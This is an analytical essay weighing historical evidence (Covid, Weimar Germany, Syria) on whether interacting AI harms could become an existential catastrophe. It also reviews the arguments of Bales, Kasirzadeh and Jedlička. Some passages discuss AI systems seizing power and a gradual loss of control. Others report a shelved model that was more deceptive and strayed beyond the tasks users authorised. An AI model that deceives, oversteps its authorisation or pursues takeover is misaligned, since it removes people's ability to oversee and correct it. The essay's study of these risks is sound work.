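Some of the damage lasted. Summers, Fong and Cook report that more intensive care staff left or went on long-term sick leave, which made it harder to work through the backlog. *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports that in October 2026 only about 65% of waits for treatment in England were shorter than 18 weeks, against a target of 92%. But the NHS had missed that target for around a decade, including several years before Covid, and family doctors now refer more patients. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes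 that performance has stabilised under the Labour government, although competing demands will probably prevent the NHS from meeting its goals. This lasting strain is closer to the column in which capacity stays at 9 than to a runaway decline.

### Disaster fatigue

People's willingness to respond can also wear out. In the Australian state of Victoria, participants in a health project regarded bushfires as routine because they had dealt with so many. When Covid arrived on top of the fires, they described their communities as exhausted, according to *Perceived impacts of COVID-19 and bushfires*. Researchers call this disaster fatigue, and Bales cites it as one reason frequent AI harms could leave available resources unused.

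There is good evidence that repeated disasters harm individuals. *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health* followed Florida residents through Hurricanes Irma and Michael. Those with greater exposure had more mental health problems and more difficulty functioning at work and socially, and residents did not get used to hurricanes. An Australian study described in InSight+ (2025) compared people whose homes had been damaged in disasters with similar people whose homes had not, and found that mental health declined more steeply with each further disaster. The University of Melbourne's *New study highlights ways multiple disasters impact public health* reports the same pattern from a review of earlier research, which found no consistent evidence that one disaster prepares people mentally for the next.

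Disasters also harm the people who respond to them. Two and a half years after Japan's 2011 earthquake, 48% of relief workers in one survey still felt strong fatigue, according to *Factors related to the fatigue of relief workers*. The survey does not show how many would have felt that way without the disaster.

A community can nevertheless become better at handling disasters while its members feel worse, because fatigue doesn't wear down procedures, contacts and equipment. For *A Rapid Assessment of Disaster Preparedness Needs and Resources*, researchers asked community organisations about preparing for hurricanes during the pandemic. Twelve participants mentioned earlier disaster training as a resource for dealing with Covid, and only one raised disaster fatigue. But the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *New Zealand sees significant decline in community resilience* reports that a survey-based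 measure of community and societal resilience fell after the country's recent disasters. That measure is closer to response capacity than a depression score is, though it depends on how people perceive their own situation.

One explanation for the mixed results comes from an expert interviewed for *Resilience of Iranian women in natural disasters*, who compared hardship to a vaccination. The expert said that women who had solved earlier problems without being overwhelmed coped better with a disaster, while severe and repeated trauma made coping harder. If this also holds for institutions, a society gains capacity from the problems it solves and loses it only from those it fails to solve. A single interview can't establish that, and a slow rise in unemployment may tire people differently than a hurricane does.

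### Capacity that grows under pressure

Covid also led to one of the fastest increases in capacity on record. A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. Within a year of its first case, Britain had developed one vaccine and secured access to two more. Hallett cites an estimate that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. That is over a hundred times the number of deaths Fetzer and Rauh attribute to disrupted hospital care. The two estimates cover different periods, but they suggest adaptation can matter far more than displacement.

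Researchers had spent decades before the pandemic on the technology behind the vaccines, partly in the hope of treating cancer, and Britain already had networks for clinical research. The government then paid for several candidate vaccines before anyone knew which would work, set up a taskforce to coordinate the search, and had regulators speed up authorisation. The same research system found that dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug, helped Covid patients. The drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021.

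Intensive care had no comparable breakthrough, because nurses cannot become experienced within a few months, however much money is spent. How quickly a society adapts therefore depends on which resource is scarce. Retraining office workers may be closer to training nurses than to developing a vaccine, whereas fixing a security flaw that AI agents exploit could take only days. Hallett also warns that Britain could lose the capabilities that worked so well unless it maintains them.

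### What AI adds to capacity

AI can supply some of the missing capacity. It can find software flaws before attackers do and recognise fraudulent emails, which would protect hospitals as well as companies. The WannaCry attack on the NHS cost £92 million, and Bales expects AI to enable more people to carry out such attacks. AI could also free some medical staff time by helping with diagnosis and paperwork, but it could not have replaced the bedside nurses whom hospitals lacked in 2020.

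A government agency that receives thousands of AI-written complaints can use AI to sort them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because a strict filter rejects complaints from real citizens, a lenient one lets too many AI-written complaints through, and a biased one favors some groups over others. They prefer forms of participation that are harder to flood, such as randomly selected citizens' panels or platforms where people vote on statements instead of submitting their own texts.

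More capacity is not enough if the problems grow faster. Suppose AI raises capacity in the illustration from 10 units to 12, but also raises the need of each of the three problems from 4 units to 5. Total need is then 15, and the shortfall has grown from 2 to 3 although society can do more than before. Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar idea as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them:

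G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap does not by itself make control inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so a government cannot use the formula to calculate how many inspectors to hire.

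For regulators, more useful figures would be staff numbers, incoming cases and time per decision, before and after both the agency and the public started using AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give good reasons to think workloads could outgrow staff, but the overload in Maricopa County came from human activists. It is not yet clear whether AI has added more to regulators' work than to their ability to do it.

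State capacity may also grow in ways that don't help with the problems citizens need solved. Bales expects that AI could weaken some states while strengthening others, or weaken a state until an authoritarian takes over and uses AI to make it powerful again. Such a government might be able to monitor every citizen but not to retrain its unemployed.

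## Historical cases of economic shock, propaganda and political collapse

States have fallen to authoritarians in hard times before. Between 1929 and 1933, Germany went through a depression, a banking crisis, deep spending cuts and a propaganda campaign against its Jewish citizens and democratic parties. In January 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, and within months Germany was a dictatorship.

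The German case alone cannot prove that these pressures did more harm together than they would have done apart, because the whole country went through all of them at once and nobody could observe what each would have done alone. Perhaps the depression would have been enough without the others.

Comparing places helps researchers separate the effects of economic shock and propaganda. The depression hit the whole country, but the bank at the centre of the crisis did business in only some cities, and radio reception was good in some districts and poor in others. With enough places, researchers can observe each factor with and without the other, much as they can compare the five nuclear plants on one coast to study the Fukushima accident. The places may still differ in ways that nobody has measured. Because the method relies on differences between places, it also misses any effect that was the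 same everywhere.

### Bank failure and older antisemitism

In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed after a textile firm that owed it a large sum went bankrupt. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compared cities where Danatbank had a branch or important corporate customers with cities where it had neither. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi share of the vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. Exposure to Danatbank added 2.9 points to that rise.

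The bank's failure probably caused this difference. Exposed cities had not moved towards the Nazis faster than other cities before the crisis, and Danatbank's corporate customers had no more debt than those of the other large banks. But fewer than half of the cities were exposed, so local exposure accounts for only about 1.3 of the 17.2 points. The banking crisis may also have won the Nazis votes nationwide, which a comparison between cities cannot show.

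Nazi newspapers blamed the crisis on Danatbank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, so Doerr and colleagues checked whether the bank's failure had a larger effect where antisemitism was already established. Exposure to the bank added 6.0 points to the Nazi gain in the 44 cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, compared with 1.9 points in the 152 cities where they had won none.

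The difference of 4.1 points is an interaction effect, measured in votes instead of harm. If A is the bank's failure and B is the antisemitic past, the 6.0 points correspond to H(A and B) − H(B alone) and the 1.9 points to H(A alone). A separate model that follows the same cities through several elections gives an interaction of 4.3 points, but its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 9. When Doerr and colleagues used earlier pogroms as the measure of antisemitism, exposure added 1.8 points in cities without a pogrom and 5.1 in cities with one, and the interaction was statistically clearer. So there is good evidence that the two factors reinforced each other, but no precise estimate of how much.

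Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis. Incomes in the cities it served fell by about 7 percentage points more than elsewhere, a drop similar to that in Danatbank's cities. But its failure had no measurable effect on votes. Newspapers wrote far less about its managers than about Goldschmidt. Doerr and colleagues take this as a sign that economic hardship helped the Nazis most when people could blame a scapegoat for it.

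The comparison with Dresdner is weaker evidence for the role of propaganda than it looks. By the study's estimates, an income loss of 7 points would have added only about 0.3 points to the Nazi vote, too little to detect in fewer than 200 cities. The Dresdner result therefore confirms that lost income explains little of Danatbank's effect, but propaganda is not the only other explanation. Customers may also have been angrier at Danatbank because its collapse set off the panic.

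### Radio under two governments

German radio carried little politics until 1929, when the government introduced political news that favoured the democratic parties. It denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to measure radio's influence. They calculated the signal strength in each district from the transmitters' location and power, then compared election results in districts with stronger and weaker signals.

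The effect depended on who controlled the stations:

| Election | Content of political radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Favoured the government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Favoured the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The reversal also appears when the researchers hold each district's signal constant, so new transmitters do not explain it. The Nazis had controlled the stations for only five weeks before the March election, and many of the poor workers their campaign targeted did not own a radio.

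The Nazis and their nationalist allies, who won 8%, had a combined majority of only about 2 points, so without the 2.9 points gained from radio they might have fallen just short. Losing that majority would not necessarily have saved German democracy, because the Nazis were already arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, and a third party, the Centre Party, helped them pass the law that let Hitler's government rule without parliament.

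Adena and colleagues also examined whether propaganda worked better on people who already agreed with it. They tested this on two later signs of antisemitism rather than on votes: readers' letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and deportations of Jews before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised deportations by 21% and letters by 22%. In cities where residents had attacked the local Jewish community during the Black Death in the 14th century, the effect was about three times as large. But in cities that had a Jewish community at that time and no pogrom, the same increase reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

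Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who recognised the propaganda as false trusted the regime less afterwards. This is plausible, but a massacre in 1349 is an indirect measure of what people believed in 1937. A more recent measure, the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party, confirms that propaganda worked better where people were receptive to it, but does not confirm that it backfired elsewhere.

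Economic hardship may also have made people more receptive to propaganda. In areas where land ownership had been unusually unequal in 1895 (one standard deviation above the average), radio had about twice its usual effect on deportations and letters. Adena and colleagues assume that people in these areas were more anxious during the depression, but did not measure anxiety. Their evidence that existing prejudice mattered is therefore much stronger than their evidence that hardship did.

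### Spending cuts and the voters who turned to the Nazis

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. German states and cities could no longer borrow on international markets, so they had less money just as more people needed help. The depression thus reduced Germany's capacity to respond to it, as Covid-19 reduced the capacity of British hospitals.

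*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines the political consequences of austerity in about a hundred German cities and a thousand districts. A one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with an increase in the Nazi vote of a quarter to half a standard deviation. To rule out other explanations, the researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets, and the result held. Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect. In a group of about 50 large cities, deaths rose more where health spending fell more, and the Nazis gained more votes in those cities.

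Galofré-Vilà and colleagues mainly estimate a single effect. To show an interaction, they would have to establish that the same cut won the Nazis more votes where some other problem was worse. They did find larger effects in districts where the Nazis had been relatively strong before 1930, in rural districts, and in districts with many self-employed people. Comparing groups of districts is only a rough test, but it suggests that austerity did not affect all voters in the same way.

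Unemployed workers, in particular, were more likely to turn to the Communists, who had traditionally represented them, or in some places the Social Democrats, than to the Nazis. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) inferred this from local results, because ballots were secret. It found that the people hurt most by the depression and most likely to oppose the government belonged to groups with different interests. The Nazis gained disproportionately among the working poor, such as self-employed people and those who helped in a family business, who still had work but in many cases had little to fall back on.

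The differences between groups came on top of a national swing in which most social groups moved towards the Nazis by about the same amount, King and colleagues write in a passage quoted by Swissinfo. According to a summary in Wilson Quarterly (2009), support was lower in Catholic regions partly because the Catholic Church urged its members not to vote for the Nazis and partly because it ran relatively well-funded welfare programmes. Either could have dampened the effect of the depression, but King and colleagues' comparison does not separate the two.

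Only two of the four studies were designed to estimate interactions:

| Study | Factor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Doerr and colleagues | Failure of Danatbank | With older antisemitism, for votes |
| Adena and colleagues | Radio | With control of the stations, for votes; with older antisemitism, for letters and deportations |
| Galofré-Vilà and colleagues | Austerity | None, apart from comparisons of split samples |
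| King and colleagues | Economic hardship | None; they compare how social groups voted |

None of these studies estimates the combined effect of the bank failure, the cuts and the propaganda. Readers also can't add the results together, because the studies cover different elections and use different units.

They also explain votes, but votes alone did not end German democracy. In November 1932, after a new government had begun to ease the cuts, the Nazi share fell from 37.3% to 33.1%. Hindenburg had refused to appoint Hitler chancellor when the party was stronger, but he changed his mind during negotiations with the former chancellor Franz von Papen and appointed him two months after the election. The two men aimed partly to restrain the Nazis. The Nazis would hardly have been in those negotiations without millions of votes, but comparing cities cannot show how likely Hindenburg was to give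 in.

### Democracies that survived the Depression

Other countries had comparable economic crises and remained democratic. In the United States, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, compared with about a third in Germany. In Denmark and Norway, around 30% of trade union members had no work in the worst years. Neither the United States, Denmark nor Norway came close to electing a fascist government.

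*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) compared 171 elections in 28 countries and found that economic decline helped far-right parties that opposed the democratic system. The accumulated loss over several years mattered more than the state of the economy in the election year. The effect was larger in countries with a short history of democracy, with extremist parties that existed before the crisis, and with electoral rules that let small parties into parliament.

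These are interactions too, since the same economic loss had different political effects under different conditions. They are harder to estimate than the interactions found by comparing German cities, because there are few countries to compare and the conditions often occur together. Germany had all of them, so we cannot tell from its case which one mattered most. None of them made collapse inevitable. Finland and Czechoslovakia were also young democracies, and both kept their elected governments throughout the Depression.

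De Bromhead and colleagues found the largest gains for the far right where governments let the slump continue. This fits the results on German austerity, but extremist gains could also have prolonged the slump, because a divided parliament with many extremists has more trouble agreeing on a recovery plan. Separating the two effects would require cases in which a country recovered or failed to recover for reasons unrelated to its politics.

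### The dispute over drought and the Syrian war

Syria is an example of how easily a plausible chain of events can pass for an established one. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*, argued that climate change had contributed to the uprising of 2011, which grew into a civil war. Their chain has four links:

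1. Climate change made a severe drought more likely.
2. The drought, which began in the winter of 2006–07, ruined harvests and drove up to 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of cities.
3. The newcomers added to unemployment, crowding and crime there.
4. These pressures contributed to the unrest.

Kelley and colleagues did not claim that drought alone caused the war, and they also blamed the government's poor management of water and farming. Their own analysis covered only the climate, using weather records and computer models to estimate that climate change had made such a drought two to three times as likely. They relied on earlier reports for migration and unrest.

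In *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) examined each link in the proposed chain from climate change to drought, migration and protest. They disputed that climate change had clearly contributed to the drought. They traced the figure of 1.5 million migrants to weak sources and considered 40,000 to 60,000 families more realistic, which would be a few hundred thousand people. Some of these people had probably left for reasons other than the drought, since the government had cut fuel subsidies for farmers in the middle of it. They found no solid evidence that the migrants had played a significant part in the early protests.

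Kelley and colleagues replied that they still considered climate a contributing factor. The criticism does not prove them wrong, because a link can be real even when evidence for it is missing. But it does show that their whole chain was much less certain than its strongest link. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four links independently had an 80% chance of being real, the whole chain would have only a 41% chance. A reader who finds each step convincing may easily overlook how uncertain the whole chain is.

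The Syrian argument also lacks the kind of comparison that makes the German studies persuasive. The same drought affected parts of Iraq and Turkey, and some Syrian towns took in many more migrants than others. If protests began earlier or grew larger in towns with more newcomers, and those towns had not already been more restless before the drought, that would strongly support the last two links in a way that even a precise rainfall estimate cannot.

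### Applying these cases to AI

The German evidence is most relevant to the links between job displacement, power and persuasion. Radio hurt the Nazis under one government and helped them under the next, which suggests that to judge the political effect of chatbots, researchers need to know who can change the chatbots' instructions as well as how persuasive they are. Velez and colleagues chose the message themselves in the covert chatbot experiment, so they measured how well it worked but not how likely a company or government is to send one.

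Radio also shows that persuasion can do lasting damage even when its effect on opinion is temporary. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in opinion had disappeared after five to ten months. Nazi radio had only five weeks to influence voters before the March 1933 election, and the new parliament gave up its power the same month. Short-lived persuasion is therefore most dangerous just before a decision that is hard to reverse.

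King and colleagues' results suggest that researchers who study AI and unemployment should also study people who still have work but fear for it, such as freelance translators whose rates are falling. These people may react most strongly, and what they do will depend partly on which parties offer them an explanation, as it did in Germany.

The comparison has limits. Interwar Germany had lost a war, was paying reparations and had been a democracy for little more than a decade. A third of its workers were unemployed, while the automation of office work has not caused unemployment on that scale so far. Radio sent everyone the same message, which opponents could hear and answer, whereas a chatbot can tell each user something different in private. That could make its propaganda harder to expose, but it also makes it harder for a movement to give all its followers the same enemy. None of these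 cases involved anything like autonomous AI, so they provide no evidence on how it would interact with the other three trends.

AI's effects may also be harder to study in the same way. Doerr and colleagues could isolate the effect of Danatbank's failure because the bank had no business in more than half of the cities. Popular chatbots reach almost every town at once, which leaves few places for comparison. Researchers would have to use smaller differences, such as a company releasing a feature in one country months earlier than in another.

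The most serious problem is selection. Historians write many books about Germany in 1933 and few about countries where a depression and an extremist movement coincided but democracy survived. Suppose 100 democracies experience both and five collapse. If historians write about all five but only five of the 95 survivors, half of the cases they describe end in collapse, although the true rate in this example is 5%. Anyone who collects historical examples of combined risks is likely to overestimate how often they end badly, because the best-known examples are those that did. De Bromhead and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including elections in which the far right did poorly.

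A similar selection can occur within a single study. A researcher who tests ten unrelated interactions, none of them real, has a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers will think that interactions are common. Doerr and colleagues deserve credit for reporting several interactions that they tested for and did not find. For example, the failure of Danatbank did not raise the Nazi vote detectably more in cities where unemployment had already risen faster, or in cities with a larger Jewish population.

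## The argument that combined harms could become a catastrophe

Bales argues that several AI harms could combine into an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One example is a world dictatorship that nobody ever manages to overthrow, unlike the German dictatorship that began in 1933, which foreign armies defeated after twelve years.

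Bales calls his argument a threat model, meaning a systematic account of one way AI could lead to catastrophe. He points out that when NASA plans a space mission, it looks for failures that are plausible enough to investigate, without having to prove that any of them will happen. He wants readers to judge his argument by the same standard.

### Bales's starting assumptions

Many accounts of AI catastrophe begin with a superintelligent system that suddenly escapes human control. Bales instead assumes that the coming decades will resemble the present in three ways:

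- No single government or company dominates the world. Even after the Cold War, other countries and companies were strong enough to limit the power of the United States.
- AI speeds up change, but people can still keep up with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none pursues its goal without limit, like the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

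He also assumes that AI will match or exceed human performance at many tasks and become central to the economy, the military and research. The three restrictions apply only at the start, so a world with many competing powers could still end up under the control of one.

This makes the argument relevant to people who consider a sudden AI takeover far-fetched. But Bales doesn't defend the assumptions, so his conclusion holds only for futures that begin this way. If AI improved within weeks from roughly human ability to far beyond it, other arguments would matter more.

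### The three premises

Bales's argument has three premises:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm.
2. The interaction between these harms will make the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

For the first premise, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. They don't all have to occur. Counting disinformation on Monday and on Tuesday as two harms would lengthen the list, so he requires categories that are natural and useful to consider separately.

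This is the best-supported premise. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he considered language models' hacking abilities rudimentary. By 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems. Lasting unemployment is less certain because AI may also create new tasks for people. Bales accepts that the job losses could be temporary.

The second premise requires a large positive interaction effect. Bales supports it mainly by describing four ways AI could weaken a society's capacity to respond. Historical cases show that such effects exist, but their size varies enormously. At Fukushima, the combination of a power cut and a flood was decisive, whereas in English hospitals the measured deaths from disrupted care were few compared with those from Covid itself. The premise is much more plausible if AI harms resemble Fukushima than if they resemble the English hospitals.

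Showing that AI harms are much worse in combination doesn't establish the third premise, because the total could still fall short of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five AI harms would each do 10 units of damage alone, and that they interact only in pairs, of which there are ten. If a catastrophe began at 100 units, each pair would have to add an average of 5 units, but if it began at 1,000, the average would have to be 95. Nobody knows which threshold is closer to reality.

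Bales also words the third premise weakly. It doesn't require the interactions to make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, although he mentions in a note that he could have worded it that way. All three premises could therefore be true even if one of the harms, such as an engineered pandemic, would have been catastrophic by itself. The stronger version is necessary to show that separately manageable harms can become a catastrophe together. Bales does, however, concentrate on cases where interactions matter a great deal.

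### Three ways it could end

In the first ending, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people, companies or countries have the best AI and use it to gain more power. Autonomous weapons and surveillance help them keep it, while disinformation and weak institutions make it harder to stop them by, for example, breaking up monopolies. The result could be totalitarian states, companies with vast political influence, or a handful of countries with almost all geopolitical power. Bales thinks widespread suffering would be likely, based on the closest historical precedents.

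The second ending is a systemic loss of control, in which organisations gradually hand most decisions to AI, as in the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Many of these systems would each serve one group's narrow interests, and competition between them could waste resources on conflicts that leave even the winners worse off. AI may also work best with targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, but these only partly reflect what people want. For example, a highly polluting industrial policy might maximise output without improving anyone's life.

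Governments already pursue economic growth, so Bales has to explain why AI would make matters worse. He expects that fewer people might benefit, that human preferences would have less influence, and that more capable systems would make larger mistakes. He adds that nobody has experience with a society run by AI, so people should be more open to the possibility of unprecedented harm. But inexperience is also a reason to be more open to unusually good results.

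In the third ending, AI systems with goals of their own seize power. Sceptics doubt that AI will be capable enough to do this, or eager enough for power to risk it. Bales replies that a takeover would require less capability and less eagerness for power in a society that other AI harms had already damaged. If powerful people had put AI systems in charge of weapons and infrastructure, the systems would have less left to seize and would risk less by trying. People would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

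Concentrated power could also make a takeover easier because one successful strike may be enough. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was dispersed. He concedes that repeated AI crises might make people more wary of AI, but he doubts that this would leave them better off overall, because the same crises would reduce their ability to act on their worries. He has no data on which effect would be larger.

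He considers the threat model plausible enough to deserve further study, but does not claim that such a catastrophe is more likely than not or that the risk already justifies countermeasures. The argument supports this modest claim. It would not support a particular probability, or a decision to move money from other AI risks to this one.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which contrasts two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, the danger is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI turning the world's resources into paperclips. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

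She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord for the decisive view. He understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The two views are closer than this suggests, because Ord's definition allows for a long build-up before the event. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he also discusses "risk factors", conditions that make humanity more susceptible to other threats. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes a trigger, which could be Ord's decisive event. Bales's first two endings are harder to fit into Ord's definition, because power could be lost gradually, without a decisive event.

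Someone who accepts only the decisive hypothesis would watch the few most capable AI systems for danger. Accepting the accumulative hypothesis would mean also watching thousands of ordinary systems in banks, newsrooms and police departments, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with an invented scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the necessary taxes. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. Fake recordings and documents are so common that people struggle to verify anything, and constant surveillance makes them afraid to speak freely.

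Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. AI had already made financial markets unstable, and now they collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to help restore order. AI errors that used to be minor disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

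The scenario clearly shows how one harm could worsen the next, but the attack in it is too large to illustrate the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh holds that a modest disturbance can bring down a society that has become fragile, whereas simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms mattered, she would have to compare the effects of the same attack on a society damaged by the preceding years and on one without that damage. If only the damaged society collapsed, the accumulated harms would explain the difference.

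The scenario also ends too early, with wars and the possibility of an irreversible collapse but no reason why the survivors could not rebuild.

### Opposition and other dampening feedback

Bales and Kasirzadeh both focus on interactions that make things worse, and Bales says explicitly that he sets other interactions aside. He also accepts that his model works only if the benefits of AI don't prevent the harms. This is in effect a fourth premise, and he considers it plausible but lacks the space to defend it.

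His choice to describe futures that go badly is sensible for finding dangers, but it weakens the support for his second premise. Harmful interactions will nearly always dominate in futures selected because they go badly, so their dominance there can't show how common such futures are among all the ones that might happen.

In August 2026, Jedlička criticised the scenarios of Kasirzadeh, as well as those of Kulveit and colleagues, for containing only reinforcing feedback and no organised opposition. His historical examples of opposition include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's opponents may be better placed to organise, because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled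 professionals.

He also expects AI to spread differently from place to place. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, might absorb job losses more easily than the United States, while China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it. If so, societies would not all become fragile at the same time, and the more stable ones could help the others.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh is mostly fair. People in her scenario are not entirely passive, but their resistance only does harm. When citizens resist expanded surveillance, governments respond with even more of it, and the protests after the blackouts add to the chaos. In a note, she asks when dampening feedback can no longer contain an escalating process, so her hypothesis allows for such feedback even though her scenario has little room for it.

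She likens accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, but her argument leaves out the kind of response that emissions prompted once people noticed the danger. Ord writes that humanity's response to climate change has lowered emissions from what they would have been under business as usual, and so reduced the risk.

The best reply to Jedlička is that opposition also requires response capacity. If the accumulated harms have already damaged that capacity, opposition may come too late or accomplish nothing. His own examples fit this reply fairly well. They show that new technology provokes resistance, but not that resistance changes the outcome, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

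### What happened in 2026

Two events in 2026 are a rough test of whether opposition and correction are missing. One was the US midterm elections in November, in which AI was a newly prominent issue. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the agenda of the new Congress, with hearings and subpoenas.

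This is the kind of organised response that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. Job losses could help AI firms politically if desperate voters blamed somebody else, but here they led to demands to restrain the firms. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour safety rules did well, which suggests that money alone did not decide the result.

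But the response was still weak. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but such a law would need President Trump's signature. Campaign speeches have a dampening effect only if they lead to laws that change what companies do.

The other event took place inside OpenAI, which in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

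OpenAI therefore gave up a planned release despite strong competition, which is evidence against the view that companies always give in to competitive pressure. The interruption was short, though, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is little evidence of what a company would do if its tests were less strict or its finances worse. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about a model that failed such a test and was released anyway.

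The tests could stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the fault was in one identifiable model. No comparable test exists for a gradual loss of jobs or trust, to which many companies' models contribute. The shelved release is therefore good evidence of dampening feedback for autonomous AI, but weak evidence of it for the slower harms on which the accumulative hypothesis depends.

Both events also happened while most people still had jobs, paid taxes and could vote out a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that opposition will weaken as AI makes people less necessary, and nothing that happened in 2026 can refute that. But the events do contradict any version of the argument in which society fails to react even at the start.

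### Why severe harm may not be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and an AI-related collapse could spread in the same way.

The reply succeeds only in part, because interconnection explains why a collapse might reach every country but not why the damage would last. Global reach matters because earlier collapses left other societies intact, and those societies could preserve knowledge and resume trade. But the world recovered from much of the disruption Covid caused, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and countries ship vaccines.

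Past recoveries are not very reassuring either. The historical record can only contain catastrophes that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to study one that it didn't. Jedlička, who expects societies to resist, also warns against this survivorship bias. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that past disasters don't prove whether humanity will recover from the next one.

They therefore require a separate argument for permanence, which depends on the outcome in question:

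| Outcome | What the argument has to explain |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Why nobody survives, although people live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees |
| Irreversible collapse | Why survivors never regain enough knowledge, organisation and production for a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's |
| Permanent disempowerment | Why people lose every realistic way of regaining influence, although they may be numerous and prosperous |

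The difference can change an estimate considerably. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* compares Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 with Rees's 2003 estimate of a 1 in 2 chance that civilisation will collapse. Ord explains that Rees meant any collapse, whereas his own definition includes only those from which civilisation cannot recover, so the two could disagree much less than the gap between their estimates implies.

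Sienicki and Sienicki express the distinction as a formula, here in words:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

In this formula, a catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster related to AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and people have a 1% chance of permanently losing their influence without a catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent outcome is then 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 1.5%. Treating every catastrophe as permanent would raise the estimate to 11%, and considering only sudden disasters would lower it to 0.5%. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario belongs to the first part of the formula, and Bales's systemic loss of control could belong to the second.

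Bales doesn't fully meet the demand for a separate argument. He writes that extreme concentration of power could last a long time if elites used their power to keep it, and that it might destroy humanity's potential if it persisted. He attaches a similar condition to systemic control loss. Only extinction is permanent by definition, and he presents it mainly as a possible result of a takeover.

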